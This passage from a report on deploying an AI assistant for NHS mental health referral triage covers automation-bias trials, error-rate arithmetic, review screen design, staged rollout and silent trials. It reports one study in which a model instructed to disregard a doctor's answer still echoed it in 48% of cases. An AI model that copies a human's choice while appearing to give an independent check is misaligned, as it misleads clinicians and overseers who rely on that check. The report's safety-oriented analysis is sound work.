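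Flashman nevertheless wants to keep the standards, which already require a named officer and a recorded decision about the remaining risk. Flashman would also give safety officers time, authority and protection, and connect digital incidents to the national system for learning from them. Roy-Highley and colleagues would combine central assessment with local risk management and a more professional safety workforce. Central assessment would partly suit a triage assistant. One expert team could test, for every trust, whether a widely used model invents facts, but it could not check local details such as who reads the perinatal team's inbox.

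A complete safety case can still depend too heavily on a clinician checking the assistant's work. In the worked log, the controls for crisis referrals, missing facts, misleading wording and suspected cancer all depend partly on someone reading the letter properly. The log scores these hazards separately, but all four controls weaken together if, for example, two nurses are off sick.

The safety officer can test how much the assistant's safety depends on the clinician's check by deleting that check from the hazard log and scoring the hazards again. If nobody read the letters behind the quotations, the likelihood of harm from a missing fact might rise from low to high, and the score from 3 to 4. The assistant's safety would then depend on how well clinicians check its output, and the trust needs evidence of how well they do this.

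Supporters of the clinician's check can fairly argue that triage has always depended on a professional reading the letter, and that no software control can replace clinical judgement about an unusual patient. The check can count as a control if the hazard log states who checks, what they must read, how many letters they can handle in an hour and how often they catch errors the trust has planted to test them. If the trust has no figure for how often planted errors are caught, the safety officer should not lower a hazard's score because of the check.

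## Keeping the decision with the clinician

A trust can require a clinician to approve every recommendation and still leave the decision to the software in practice. The clinician makes the decision only if they would choose a different team when the patient's record supports it. They are less likely to do so because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other available evidence shows it is wrong.

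*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error. Clinicians make commission errors when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. An example is a nurse sending the 22-year-old to the community team because the assistant named it. Clinicians make omission errors when they fail to act because the software did not prompt them, and a nurse would make one by missing a suicide plan on page 3 that the assistant did not mention.

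### Trials with correct and faulty advice

The most direct test of commission errors with a language model took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to judge a model's output critically. Half the doctors, chosen at random, were offered the model's own recommendations, and the other half were offered versions with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

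Assessors scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which advice each doctor had received. The average score was 84.9% for doctors given error-free advice and 73.3% for those given some faulty advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The second group's advice contained errors in only half the cases, so if these doctors did as well as the first group on the other half, they scored about 28 points lower on the cases with faulty advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether faulty advice is worse than none.

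Good advice can help doctors considerably. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Doctors scored 75% with ordinary reference sources, 82% when they answered first and revised after seeing the model's answer, and 85% when they saw the model's answer first. The model alone scored 87%, not significantly different from the doctors who used it. Among the doctors who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the model's answer and fell in 12.

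An earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found a wider gap when it tested 50 doctors on the same kind of case. The doctors' median score was only slightly higher with GPT-4 (76%) than without it (74%), although the model alone scored 92%.

Reviews show the same pattern. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. People with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies, but on average they did slightly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Medical Economics reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that doctors with AI did no better than AI alone. It suggests that one cause is algorithm aversion, the tendency to override advice even after learning that it is more accurate than one's own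 judgement.

These averages combine two behaviours that Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured separately in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. In their study, 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone, then saw a model's answer with cited sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the doctors were wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 64.3% of the time. They gave up a right answer 35.4% of the time when the model was wrong.

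### Evidence from triage and primary care

None of these trials involved choosing a specialist team from a referral. Studies in triage and primary care are closer to that task, but most measure something other than automation bias.

At six American emergency departments, triage nurses and a model each predicted which patients the hospital would admit. According to epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025), across 46,912 visits the nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve the results. This suggests that the nurses had little information about admission that the model lacked. In referral triage, a clinician may know that a team has stopped taking patients this week, so human review may add more than it did in the emergency departments.

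Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, tested 59 nurses and nine doctors on invented primary care cases. Each participant accepted or rejected 21 recommendations, 11 of them deliberately wrong. They accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the right ones. They also reported less trust in the wrong recommendations, so some evidently accepted advice they doubted.

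A doctor who agrees with wrong advice might have made the same error without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who could not see it still did so 38.8% of the time, because the difficult cases misled them too. This difference was not statistically significant in this small study.

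Evidence from routine care is harder to interpret. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 online primary care consultations in which clinicians chose the AI's top-ranked diagnosis 60.9% of the time. The clinicians had seen the AI's list, so this figure measures agreement, not accuracy. Similarly, if clinicians in a triage service approve 95% of recommendations, the model may be excellent or the clinicians may not be reviewing its recommendations carefully.

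The trial in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* had a more reassuring result. Researchers could not reliably tell from doctors' notes whether the chatbot had been involved. This is evidence against widespread copying, though an occasional doctor could still have adopted a wrong assessment.

### Working out the final error rate

A trust can estimate what review achieves from three numbers: the model's error rate (w), how often clinicians follow wrong advice (f) and how often they wrongly override right advice (o). If clinicians choose the right team whenever they override wrong advice, then:

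final error = w × f + (1 − w) × o

Suppose clinicians working without an assistant choose the wrong team for 5% of referrals and the model is wrong for 4%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 referrals.

| | Wrong advice followed | Right advice overridden | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without an assistant | | | 50 |
| Model without review | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Review with f = 60% and o = 2% | 24 | 19 | 43 |
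| Review with f = 90% and o = 2% | 36 | 19 | 55 |

With f at 60%, clinicians correct 16 of the model's 40 errors but introduce 19 of their own. The final error rate is 4.3%, which is lower than for unaided triage but slightly higher than for the model alone. With f at 90%, they correct only four errors and the rate rises to 5.5%, so the service would make fewer mistakes without the assistant.

Review reduces errors only if clinicians correct more than they introduce. With f at 60%, they would have to override fewer than 16 of the 960 right recommendations, or about 1.7%. Few clinicians could be that selective. With the rates Choudhury and colleagues measured, 50% for f and 16.5% for overriding right recommendations, the final error rate would be about 18%. This figure is not a forecast for a triage service, because more than half the advice in the experiment was wrong and participants had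 good reason to be suspicious. The researchers also counted 50 missing responses as rejections. Even if all 50 concerned right recommendations, participants would still have rejected 9% of the right advice.

The formula may understate the final error rate because it counts a referral as correct whenever the clinician rejects a wrong team. In a service with eight teams, the clinician may then choose another wrong one. If that happened in a quarter of the 16 corrections, the final error rate would be 4.7% instead of 4.3%. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) uses a similar formula with a term for the clinician's own accuracy.

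The three numbers also affect one another. Tajima cites experiments in which people agreed with a model about 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate, and 82% when told it was 95% accurate. People may therefore scrutinise a better model less. If w fell to 2% while f rose to 90%, the final error rate would be 3.8%, and more than half of those errors would come from clinicians overriding correct recommendations.

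Tajima estimates that a model must be about 89% accurate to keep errors below 10% when inexperienced nurses use it for complex tasks. No trust should adopt this threshold, because the reliance figures behind it come from members of the public predicting the outcomes of speed dates.

### Why an average cannot settle whether review is worthwhile

In the worked example, review with f at 60% raises the number of errors from 40 to 43, but it may still reduce harm. Suppose that an ordinary misrouting does one unit of harm, and that four of the 16 errors clinicians correct concern patients with psychosis and would each do ten units. Review then prevents 52 units of harm (4 × 10 + 12). If the 19 patients whose correct recommendations are overridden all go to teams that quickly forward them, review adds only 19 units. Review would add more harm than it prevented if clinicians corrected trivial errors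 and overrode correct recommendations to send patients to the psychosis team.

A test on 1,000 past referrals might not include rare cases, such as a GP phoning an hour after sending the letter to say that the patient has bought a rope. A clinician can act on that call, but an assistant that reads only the letter and the record cannot. An error rate measured without such cases does not reflect the value of having a clinician available for them.

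Accountability is a separate reason for review. Patients and GPs need someone who can explain the choice of team, and the law requires meaningful human involvement unless the trust meets the stricter conditions for automated decisions. Accountability is also a reason to make the review effective, because a clinician who approves recommendations without reading the referrals can be blamed for mistakes they did nothing to prevent.

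A trust therefore needs to measure f and o for itself, with separate figures for the most dangerous errors. It can do this in a simulation by giving its triage clinicians past referrals that a panel has reviewed, with some deliberately wrong recommendations. The wrong recommendations should be rare, because clinicians who expect half the recommendations to be wrong will check more carefully than they would at work.

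### Judging before or after seeing the recommendation

Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that people rely less on wrong advice if they must decide before seeing it. Everett and colleagues found no clear advantage to deciding first. Doctors who saw the model's answer first scored three points higher overall than those who decided first, a difference too small for the trial to detect reliably. They scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, and spent about a minute less on each case.

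That trial is a weak guide to triage for two reasons. The model did better than the unaided doctors, so seeing its answer early usually moved them towards a better answer. Doctors in both groups also had to write out several diagnoses with evidence for and against each, whereas a triage nurse might accept the suggested team with one click.

For triage, the better design to start with has the nurse read the letter and record its urgency and a provisional team before she sees the assistant's recommendation. If the two agree, she confirms the choice. If they differ, the screen shows both teams' criteria side by side and she decides. This adds little work, because she has to read the letter anyway. The provisional choices also let the trust count how often the recommendation leads her to change a right decision to a wrong one, which it could not learn from final decisions alone.

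Some clinicians will click any team just to see the assistant's answer. A reviewer who enters "community team" for 58 of 60 referrals and then changes half of them has probably done this. If many reviewers do it, they may have too little time, or they may have found that choosing a team first is pointless for simple referrals. The trust could then drop that step for a defined group, such as patients with dementia returning to a team that knows them.

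The assistant must form its recommendation without seeing the clinician's choice. Otherwise it could repeat that choice and seem to confirm it without adding an independent check. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that when the model answered first, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 3% of cases. This rose to 48% when the model had already seen the doctor's answer, even though it had instructions to disregard it.

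### Showing evidence, alternatives and confidence

Supporting evidence makes people more willing to accept advice, whether or not the advice is right. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors kept their own right answer over the model's wrong one in 23 of 25 cases where they judged that no citation supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought one did. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

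The form of an explanation may matter too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each, either with no advice or with GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over no advice, while the other two formats produced no clear gain. When the model's first choice was wrong, radiologists followed it in 63% to 80% of cases if they saw the ranked list, and in 25% to 31% if they saw one of the other formats.

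The comparison is not entirely fair, because the model was right more often when it reasoned step by step. Among cases where its answers were equally right or wrong in every format, the benefit of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. The result for ranked lists is still a reason to be cautious about showing a second-choice team, and a trust should test its review screen with and without a second choice.

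A plausible reason for these mixed findings, given in *Trusting the Tool*, is that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than doing the task alone. A clinician using a triage assistant can check "The GP writes that colleagues are poisoning the patient's tea (page 2, last paragraph)" in seconds if the screen opens the letter at that line, but would have to read everything to check "The overall presentation is consistent with early psychosis". The screen should therefore show a short quotation in context, beside the team criterion it is meant to satisfy. It should also show any passage that points to another team, since a set of accurate quotations can still be one-sided.

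A confidence score is harder to justify, because an overconfident score encourages clinicians to check less carefully than they should. A trust should not display the score unless local tests show it is well calibrated for each team.

### The Oxford map and highlighted text

The Oxford researchers, Taylor and colleagues, proposed a different kind of screen. They argue that it may be impossible to explain a language model's inner workings directly, and suggest "interpretability through presentation", which means showing the main stages of the computation as pictures that a clinician can question. Their prototype consists of a map of similar patients and a highlighted copy of the notes.

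To make the map, the model turns each referral into a list of 768 numbers, and a second program reduces each list to a point on a flat page. Referrals with similar lists should appear close together. The map shows the training referrals, grouped by the team that accepted them, and marks the new patient with a red cross. If the 22-year-old's cross falls among the psychosis team's patients, the referral resembles those the team has accepted before. A cross that falls between two groups would suggest an unusual case that needs closer reading.

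Darker blue in the copy of the notes marks the words that the classifier weighted more heavily in recommending the team. The researchers demonstrated this on four notes that a clinician had invented. In one, about a patient with signs of dementia, much of the highlighting was on the memory problems and the planned next steps. Such highlighting could help a clinician quickly find the relevant passage in a 40-page record.

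The main objection is that the highlighted text may not be the reason for the recommendation. Before the classifier weighs a word, the language model has mixed information from the surrounding text into the numbers that represent it. The word "memory", highlighted in dark blue, may therefore carry information from a clinic's address two lines above. A high weight also does not prove that removing the word would have changed the recommendation.

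A trust can test this by deleting the highlighted sentences from a set of past referrals and running the model again. It should also run the model with the same amount of unhighlighted text deleted instead, for comparison. If the recommendations usually stay the same without the highlighted sentences, the model did not depend on that wording. It may still have used the same fact from elsewhere in the record, because clinical records often state a fact several times.

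Reducing 768 numbers to two discards information, so patients who appear close together on the map may differ in important ways. Everyone on the Oxford map had been accepted by one of five specialist teams, according to the 14-day rule, so a new patient who needs none of those teams will still appear near patients they accepted.

Highlighting could still show that the model relies on a bad shortcut, for example if the darkest words in a note were the name of a clinic building. It could also cause omission errors if clinicians read only the blue text, so the screen should show the highlights only after the clinician has read the note once. The Oxford team has not yet tested whether clinicians make better decisions with either feature. A general model's written reasons could also mislead clinicians, since they may not describe how the model reached its answer. Clinicians should use highlights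 and written reasons to find evidence in the record, then decide whether that evidence meets the team's criteria.

### When the assistant should stay silent

If the assistant abstains on doubtful referrals, it cannot mislead clinicians with wrong recommendations on them, but this reduces total errors only if clinicians route those referrals well on their own. They are likely to be the hardest cases. Suppose the assistant makes 40 errors in 1,000 referrals, 20 of them among the 100 most doubtful. If clinicians follow 60% of its wrong recommendations (f) and wrongly override 2% of its correct ones (o), there are about 43 final errors when it always answers. If it abstains on the doubtful 100, the other 900 produce about 30 final errors. The total is then 40 if clinicians working alone misroute 10 of the doubtful 100, and 45 if they misroute 15.

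Urgent cases need a separate process. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested a consumer tool on 60 cases written by clinicians and found that it rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. A referral assistant has a different task, but the result shows how badly a widely used system can fail on the most dangerous cases.

Once the clinician has recorded a letter's urgency, a separate program could search the letter for signs of danger, provided that it can raise a referral's priority but not lower it. The screen should not display "no risk found", because a tired clinician may take that as permission to stop reading.

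### Making refusal slower than acceptance

If a clinician sends a patient to the wrong team, that team can still notice and forward the referral. If the clinician wrongly returns the referral to the GP, a specialist might never look at it again. The assistant should therefore never suggest a refusal, and its screen should not have a one-click button for returning referrals. To return one, the clinician should have to name the unmet criterion or missing information, write what the GP should do next, and sign the reply. The experiments described above did not test this rule, which is based on the unequal consequences of the two mistakes.

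*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Gatekeeping in Referrals to Specialized Care* studied gatekeeping software using 45,039 referrals. Human gatekeepers had authorised 37% of them at the first assessment and asked for more information about the rest. A hurried reviewer who agreed with a model trained on such decisions could send back most of a day's referrals, which is what the rule is meant to prevent.

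### Overrides and the time to make them

Recording the reasons for overrides is as valuable as recording the reasons for transfers between teams. For example, "team now requires a physical health check first" could reveal a rule missing from the directory. Override rates can be a warning sign after launch, but staff need the reasons to find out what has gone wrong.

Asking clinicians for a reason only when they disagree with the assistant gives busy clinicians an incentive to accept its recommendation, especially if accepting takes one click and overriding takes three sentences. Asking them to choose a reason from a short list in both cases would avoid this. The list for overrides might include "new information by telephone", "local rule missing from directory" and "assistant misread the letter", with free text optional.

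An override does not prove that the assistant was wrong, because human reviewers also disagree with each other. In the gatekeeping study, two reviewers agreed on only 79.8% of referrals. A panel should read samples of both overrides and accepted recommendations.

These controls work only if clinicians have enough time. In the Spanish simulation, consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer. At four minutes each, 60 referrals take four hours to read, and the same proportional increase would add about 26 minutes. The trust should put this time in clinicians' job plans and limit the number of referrals per session. Direct evidence on a safe limit is lacking. Choudhury and colleagues gave one of their two groups 45 seconds per case, but the groups also saw different cases, so the study cannot isolate the effect of time pressure.

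### Who may review, and how they keep their skills

Experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions had all been right, which gave the readers reason to trust the system.

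Training in how AI works does not replace clinical experience, since faulty advice misled the doctors in Pakistan despite their 20-hour course. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists as well as junior trainees agree more often with wrong AI output. This matters at a single point of access because a nurse with 15 years in a community team may have little experience of eating disorders. She needs a quick way to ask a clinician from the eating disorders team.

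Anyone who reviews the assistant's suggestions should be a registered clinician who has shown that they can triage that service's referrals without it. A trust could give each new reviewer 50 past referrals that a panel has already judged, and discuss any errors with them before granting access. The reviewer also needs the authority to choose any team for a referral. Administrators can check that a letter is complete and belongs to the right patient, but they should not approve the clinical decision.

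Clinicians' skills may decline once the assistant is in daily use. Medical Economics mentions that this has already happened among endoscopists who used AI to help them examine the bowel. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that relying on a model may weaken trainees' ability to generate possible diagnoses, recognise deterioration and revise a decision. Much of that warning rests on opinion articles and surveys, so it does not show how large the risk is.

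High scores with an assistant do not show that people are learning. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a model identified the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students without one. The higher score was achieved with the model available, so it does not show how well those students would diagnose if the model failed.

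Triage staff could lose local knowledge as well as other skills. A nurse who joins after the launch may never learn which team takes a 66-year-old with early memory problems, because it is always shown on the screen. Recording a provisional choice gives her some practice, but she also needs to know which choices were right. Specialist teams could report each month on the patients they redirected after assessment.

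The trust should also measure unaided triage once or twice a year, using a new set of panel-reviewed referrals. Otherwise it could mistake a decline in clinicians' unaided performance for a greater benefit from the assistant. If their unaided error rate rose from 5% to 8% over two years while the assisted rate stayed at 4.3%, the improvement would look larger, although patients had gained nothing. The service would also be more vulnerable if the software failed.

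### How a GP or patient can challenge the result

Even careful reviewers will sometimes be wrong, and the GP or patient may be the first to notice. For elective services, if a GP still wants a referral after receiving advice, NHS England expects them to add clinical context where needed. Trusts and integrated care boards should resolve wider concerns through local governance, with support from NHS England if they cannot. That support focuses on "learning, consistency and improvement", so it does not offer individual patients a quick appeal.

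Jess's Rule asks GPs to think again if a patient has come three times with the same symptoms and still has no clear diagnosis. Pulse's *Jess's Rule does not give GPs 'automatic right' to refer* reports that trusts should recognise when the rule applies, but that consultant-led triage will still decide whether the patient needs an appointment. GPs who commented on the article feared an endless exchange of advice while the risk stayed with them.

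A mental health trust should set up its own route before it introduces an assistant. For the 22-year-old, the decision letter to the GP and patient should state:

- which team will see the patient, and the main reason
- that software made a recommendation and a clinician decided
- the name of the accountable clinician
- a telephone number for new information or disagreement, and when to expect an answer
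- what to do if the patient gets worse.

A GP should be able to get a decision reviewed by saying, "I think this is psychosis, and the community team cannot see him for five weeks," without having to prove that the software made a mistake. A clinician who did not make the first decision should then reread the referral without seeing the assistant's recommendation. Rerunning the assistant on the same letter would probably add nothing, and seeing its answer could bias the second clinician as well.

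The patient or a relative should be able to use the same number. They may know something the letter leaves out, for example that the patient has stopped eating because he thinks his food is poisoned too. Staff should add this to the record and reassess the urgency the same day. Until the second clinician decides, the referral should stay open with the first team and a named person should be responsible for it, so that the patient does not lose their place in the queue because of the challenge.

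If the second review does not settle the disagreement, the GP should be able to speak to the consultant who oversees triage. The patient can ask the trust's Patient Advice and Liaison Service for help or make a formal complaint, but both are too slow for someone whose condition is deteriorating. The trust should record every successful challenge as a triage error, even if a clinician approved the recommendation. It should send each record to the people who maintain the directory and the hazard log.

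## Introducing the assistant in stages

Tests on past referrals and simulations cannot show how the assistant will handle new letters on the trust's own systems while patients are waiting for care. A trust can find out by introducing the assistant in four stages, each of which exposes more patients to its mistakes. The table gives illustrative limits for the hazard workshop's mental health trust, which receives 12,000 referrals a year.

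| Stage | Condition for starting | What happens | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The assistant has passed the test on past referrals, and the impact assessment and safety case cover live data | The assistant processes every new referral for three months, but nobody doing triage sees its output | It reads the wrong patient's record once, or gives no usable answer for more than 2% of a week's referrals |
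| Pilot | Silent running has covered about 3,000 referrals, and recall for each team meets the pass mark | Three clinicians use the assistant for 300 referrals, and a second clinician reads every letter before the decision takes effect | A clinician accepts one seriously wrong recommendation |
| One locality | The trust has explained and corrected every serious error in the pilot | All triage clinicians in one locality use the assistant for six months, and a second clinician reads a random tenth of the letters | Serious misrouting is more common than in unaided triage, or urgent letters wait longer |
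| Wider use | Patients in the first locality do at least as well as before | Another locality joins every two months, after a short silent run of its own | The same limits, applied to each locality separately |

A serious misrouting here means a wrong choice of team that a clinical panel thinks could lead to severe injury or death. The trust should set the limits before each stage begins and update the safety case to match. Any triage clinician should be able to switch the recommendations off, but only the clinical safety officer and the consultant who oversees triage should be able to approve a restart.

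### What happens during silent running

The 2025 abstract of *Artificial intelligence in context* defines a silent trial as connecting an AI system to the systems it will work with, without affecting patient care. In a test on past referrals, an analyst has already extracted the letters and notes, but in live use an attachment may reach the record an hour after the letter, a scanned page may come out blank, or the supplier's service may fail. A silent trial lets the trust count these problems before anyone depends on the assistant.

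Silent running also shows the real mix of referrals, which may include far fewer patients with psychosis than the test set did. Because clinicians are still triaging unaided, the trust can record how long they take and how often they choose the wrong team, which it will need for comparison later.

Sometimes the assistant will be right when the clinician is wrong. Suppose it recommends the psychosis team for the 22-year-old, but the nurse sends him to the community team. If nobody reads the output for three months, the trust will have ignored information that could have helped him. A clinician who takes no part in triage should therefore read the most dangerous disagreements every day, after the nurse has recorded her decision, and correct any mistakes. This departs slightly from a strict silent trial, but the trust can still analyse the nurse's original decision.

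The trust will have to write its own plan for the silent stage. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published examples, wide variation in how researchers described them, and no formal guidelines. The international CANAIRI project is developing guidance, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. One NHS study of AI triage in general practice, listed in Veeva's *Improving the accuracy of artificial intelligence triage in primary care*, includes a silent stage called "prospective background evaluation".

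Silent running cannot show how clinicians will react to the recommendations, so it leaves the final error rate unknown. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of language models that assess other systems' output, treats silent running as an intermediate step. It suggests models that influence clinical decisions may need pragmatic trials, which test them under ordinary working conditions.

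### How many referrals are enough

Suppose the trust finds no serious misrouting in 300 referrals. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean run would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. A rate above 1% is therefore hard to reconcile with the result, and 1% is called the upper 95% limit. For n referrals without a serious misrouting:

upper 95% limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

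The trust needs about 3,000 referrals without a serious misrouting to bring the limit down to 0.1%. At 12,000 referrals a year, a rate of 1% would mean 120 serious misroutings and a rate of 0.1% would mean 12. A run of 300 referrals without a serious misrouting, which would take this trust about nine days, is weak evidence of safety.

If one serious misrouting occurs among the 3,000 referrals, the limit rises to about 0.16%. The trust would then need about 4,700 referrals in total, with no second case, to bring the limit down to 0.1%. The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious misrouting. If they notice only half, finding none in 300 referrals gives a limit of about 2%.

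The limits are much wider for small groups. If 3% of referrals concern psychosis, 300 referrals include about nine psychosis cases. Even if the assistant routes all nine correctly, its true error rate for psychosis could be as high as 28%. Collecting 300 psychosis referrals would take about ten months, so the trust will have to rely partly on past ones.

Reading 3,000 letters at ten minutes each takes 500 clinician-hours. Reviewers could save time by reading only the letters on which the assistant and the clinician chose different teams. If the two disagreed on 10% of letters, this would take 50 hours and would cover every case in which the assistant might have persuaded a clinician to abandon the right team. It would miss patients whom both sent to the same wrong team. Even if reviewers also read a random sample of 300 of the other 2,700 letters and found no such patients, there could still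 be 27 among the 2,700. The trust could then say a good deal about the harm the assistant might add, but could not claim that the overall rate of serious misrouting was below 0.1%.

### The pilot with a second reader

In the pilot, a second clinician reads each letter without seeing the assistant's recommendation or the first clinician's choice. If the two clinicians disagree, they discuss the patient before the letter goes to any team. The second reading protects patients and gives the trust its first evidence from live referrals of how often clinicians follow wrong recommendations.

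That evidence will be imprecise. If the assistant is wrong for 4% of referrals, the pilot will include about 12 wrong recommendations. If clinicians follow six of them, the true proportion followed could be between about 25% and 75%. The second reading may also change the first clinician's behaviour. A nurse who knows a colleague will read every letter may relax, or may take extra care because the colleague will see her mistakes.

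A serious error should pause the pilot, but it need not end the project. Even if the true rate of serious misrouting were 0.1%, there would be a 26% chance of at least one case in 300 referrals. The trust should find the cause, correct it and repeat the relevant tests. If the correction changes the model or prompt, the count of referrals without a serious error should restart, because the earlier ones tested a different assistant.

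### A Chilean hospital's second check

*Supporting the classification of patients in public hospitals in Chile* (Dunstan, Villena and colleagues, 2021) describes a safer arrangement used at Hospital Sótero del Río in Santiago, where the software checks decisions that staff have already made. Chilean law guarantees a maximum wait for 85 health problems. A member of staff reads each referral and decides whether the guarantee covers the patient. If they wrongly put a covered patient on the ordinary list, the patient may wait much longer.

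The program checks only the ordinary list and flags patients who may belong on the guaranteed one. A member of staff accepts or rejects each suggestion. In seven months of voluntary use, the program checked 4,472 referrals and flagged 129. Of these flags, 87 were correct, or 1.9% of all referrals checked.

The program also missed many patients. On a separate set of referrals labelled by experts, 92% of its positive answers were right, but it found only 55% of the patients whom the guarantee covered. Many of the patients it missed were cataract cases. If it missed the same proportion in use, about 70 more misplaced patients stayed on the ordinary list.

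Dunstan and colleagues do not report whether the 87 patients received treatment sooner. The member of staff who used the program also judged who was right in each disagreement, without an independent check. The task was also simpler than mental health triage, because the program chose between two lists using the patient's age and a referral text that averaged about five words.

An NHS trust could still copy the arrangement for its first live use. Clinicians would triage every letter unaided, and the assistant would then flag only patients who might need a more urgent or more specialised team. This would save no time, but a wrong flag would occupy a clinician for only a few minutes. The arrangement would also add a safeguard without weakening the existing one, provided clinicians did not read less carefully because they expected the software to catch their mistakes.

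### The CHRONOSIG project in Oxford

CHRONOSIG is a research project to develop a mental health triage assistant. One of its leaders, Andrey Kormilitzin, is also an author of the 2024 Oxford paper. The researchers planned to use records from four NHS trusts and leave one sample unused until the final test. Simulated triage teams would then decide where to send the same patients, with and without the tool.

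The main outcome was to be the time spent on each patient. The researchers also planned to measure agreement within and between the teams, look for signs of automation bias, and identify cases where the tool and the clinicians consistently disagreed. A patient researcher would observe the meetings. This design would have tested how clinicians and software perform together, which the published accuracy figures do not measure. But it would not have shown what happened to real patients, and Oxford Health says the simulations are for "pre-clinical use".

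The published evaluation is narrower than that plan. *Evaluating AI-augmented decision support tool to assist referrals into secondary mental healthcare* describes interviews about barriers to adoption, conducted by Oxford AHSN, a regional body that helps the NHS take up new technology. People working in the referral pathway thought the tool could be useful, particularly at a single point of access, and saw a summary of the patient's psychiatric history as one of its main benefits. They wanted more evidence that it could send patients to the right team. Dan Joyce, another of the project's leaders, said the findings led the researchers to change direction and build "what clinicians want, rather than what we had expected".

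A summary is also the feature the hazard workshop removed. Oxford Academic Health Partners' *Augmenting clinical decision making with Chronosig* goes further, suggesting that teams would need to review only the recommendation and its justification instead of the full record. That would save the most time but remove much of the clinician's independent check. The same page describes CHRONOSIG as an early-stage tool that needs commercial partners and an economic analysis. A search in early December 2026 found no clinical trial of it.

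### AI on incoming NHS referrals

The closest NHS deployment to a triage assistant is in Scotland, where NHS Lothian and the consultancy Deloitte developed a gastroenterology system called RITA. NHS England's *Using intelligent automation to improve the triage and referral management pathway* describes how RITA was trained on 12,000 past referrals to predict urgency and the next step, such as an urgent endoscopy. It ran in parallel with clinicians from January 2019. A year later it went live for two low-risk groups of patients, and clinicians reviewed every case after the software made its decision.

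That order was sensible, but the published results are limited. According to the case study, RITA automatically triages 40% to 50% of urgent suspected cancer referrals, which shortens the pathway by an estimated one to three days. The case study includes no error counts or methods, and no explanation of how a trial in low-risk groups led to automatic triage of suspected cancer. RITA can also complete some triage without a clinician, so a trust that copied this would have to meet the rules on automated decisions.

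Deloitte also received a £1 million contract to research and evaluate RITA. Contracts Finder (2021), the government's procurement site, lists the contract as running from November 2020 to September 2021. NICE (2024), a software company unrelated to the health institute with the same initials, published its own case study of a virtual assistant in the Lothian department. A trust can learn from these accounts what the suppliers built, but they are not independent evidence that patients benefited.

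Between 2020 and 2024, the national AI in Health and Care Award funded independent evaluations of 13 technologies that were close to wider use. NHS England's *Planning and implementing real world AI evaluations* reports that some of the evaluators found accuracy results that differed from those the companies had reported.

Other recent NHS projects involve different tasks. HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026) reports that the tool reduced phone queues by 29% at a GP partnership in Sussex, but that does not show whether patients reached the right care. The University of Oxford describes an 18-month evaluation of AI triage at the same partnership, which will examine waits for same-day care, continuity and value for money. The supplier is a partner in the evaluation.

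The search found no independent evaluation of an NHS trust using AI to recommend specialist teams for live referrals. Foley and colleagues may find more in their review, which will collect data on harmful outcomes and near misses as well as accuracy. They expected to finish extracting the data in November 2026.

### Comparing care with and without the assistant

A trust that introduces an assistant could produce some of this missing evidence, but only if it plans the comparison before the first locality starts using it.

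| Design | What the trust compares | Main biases that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Referrals before the launch with those after it | Season, staffing, new rules and anything else that changed |
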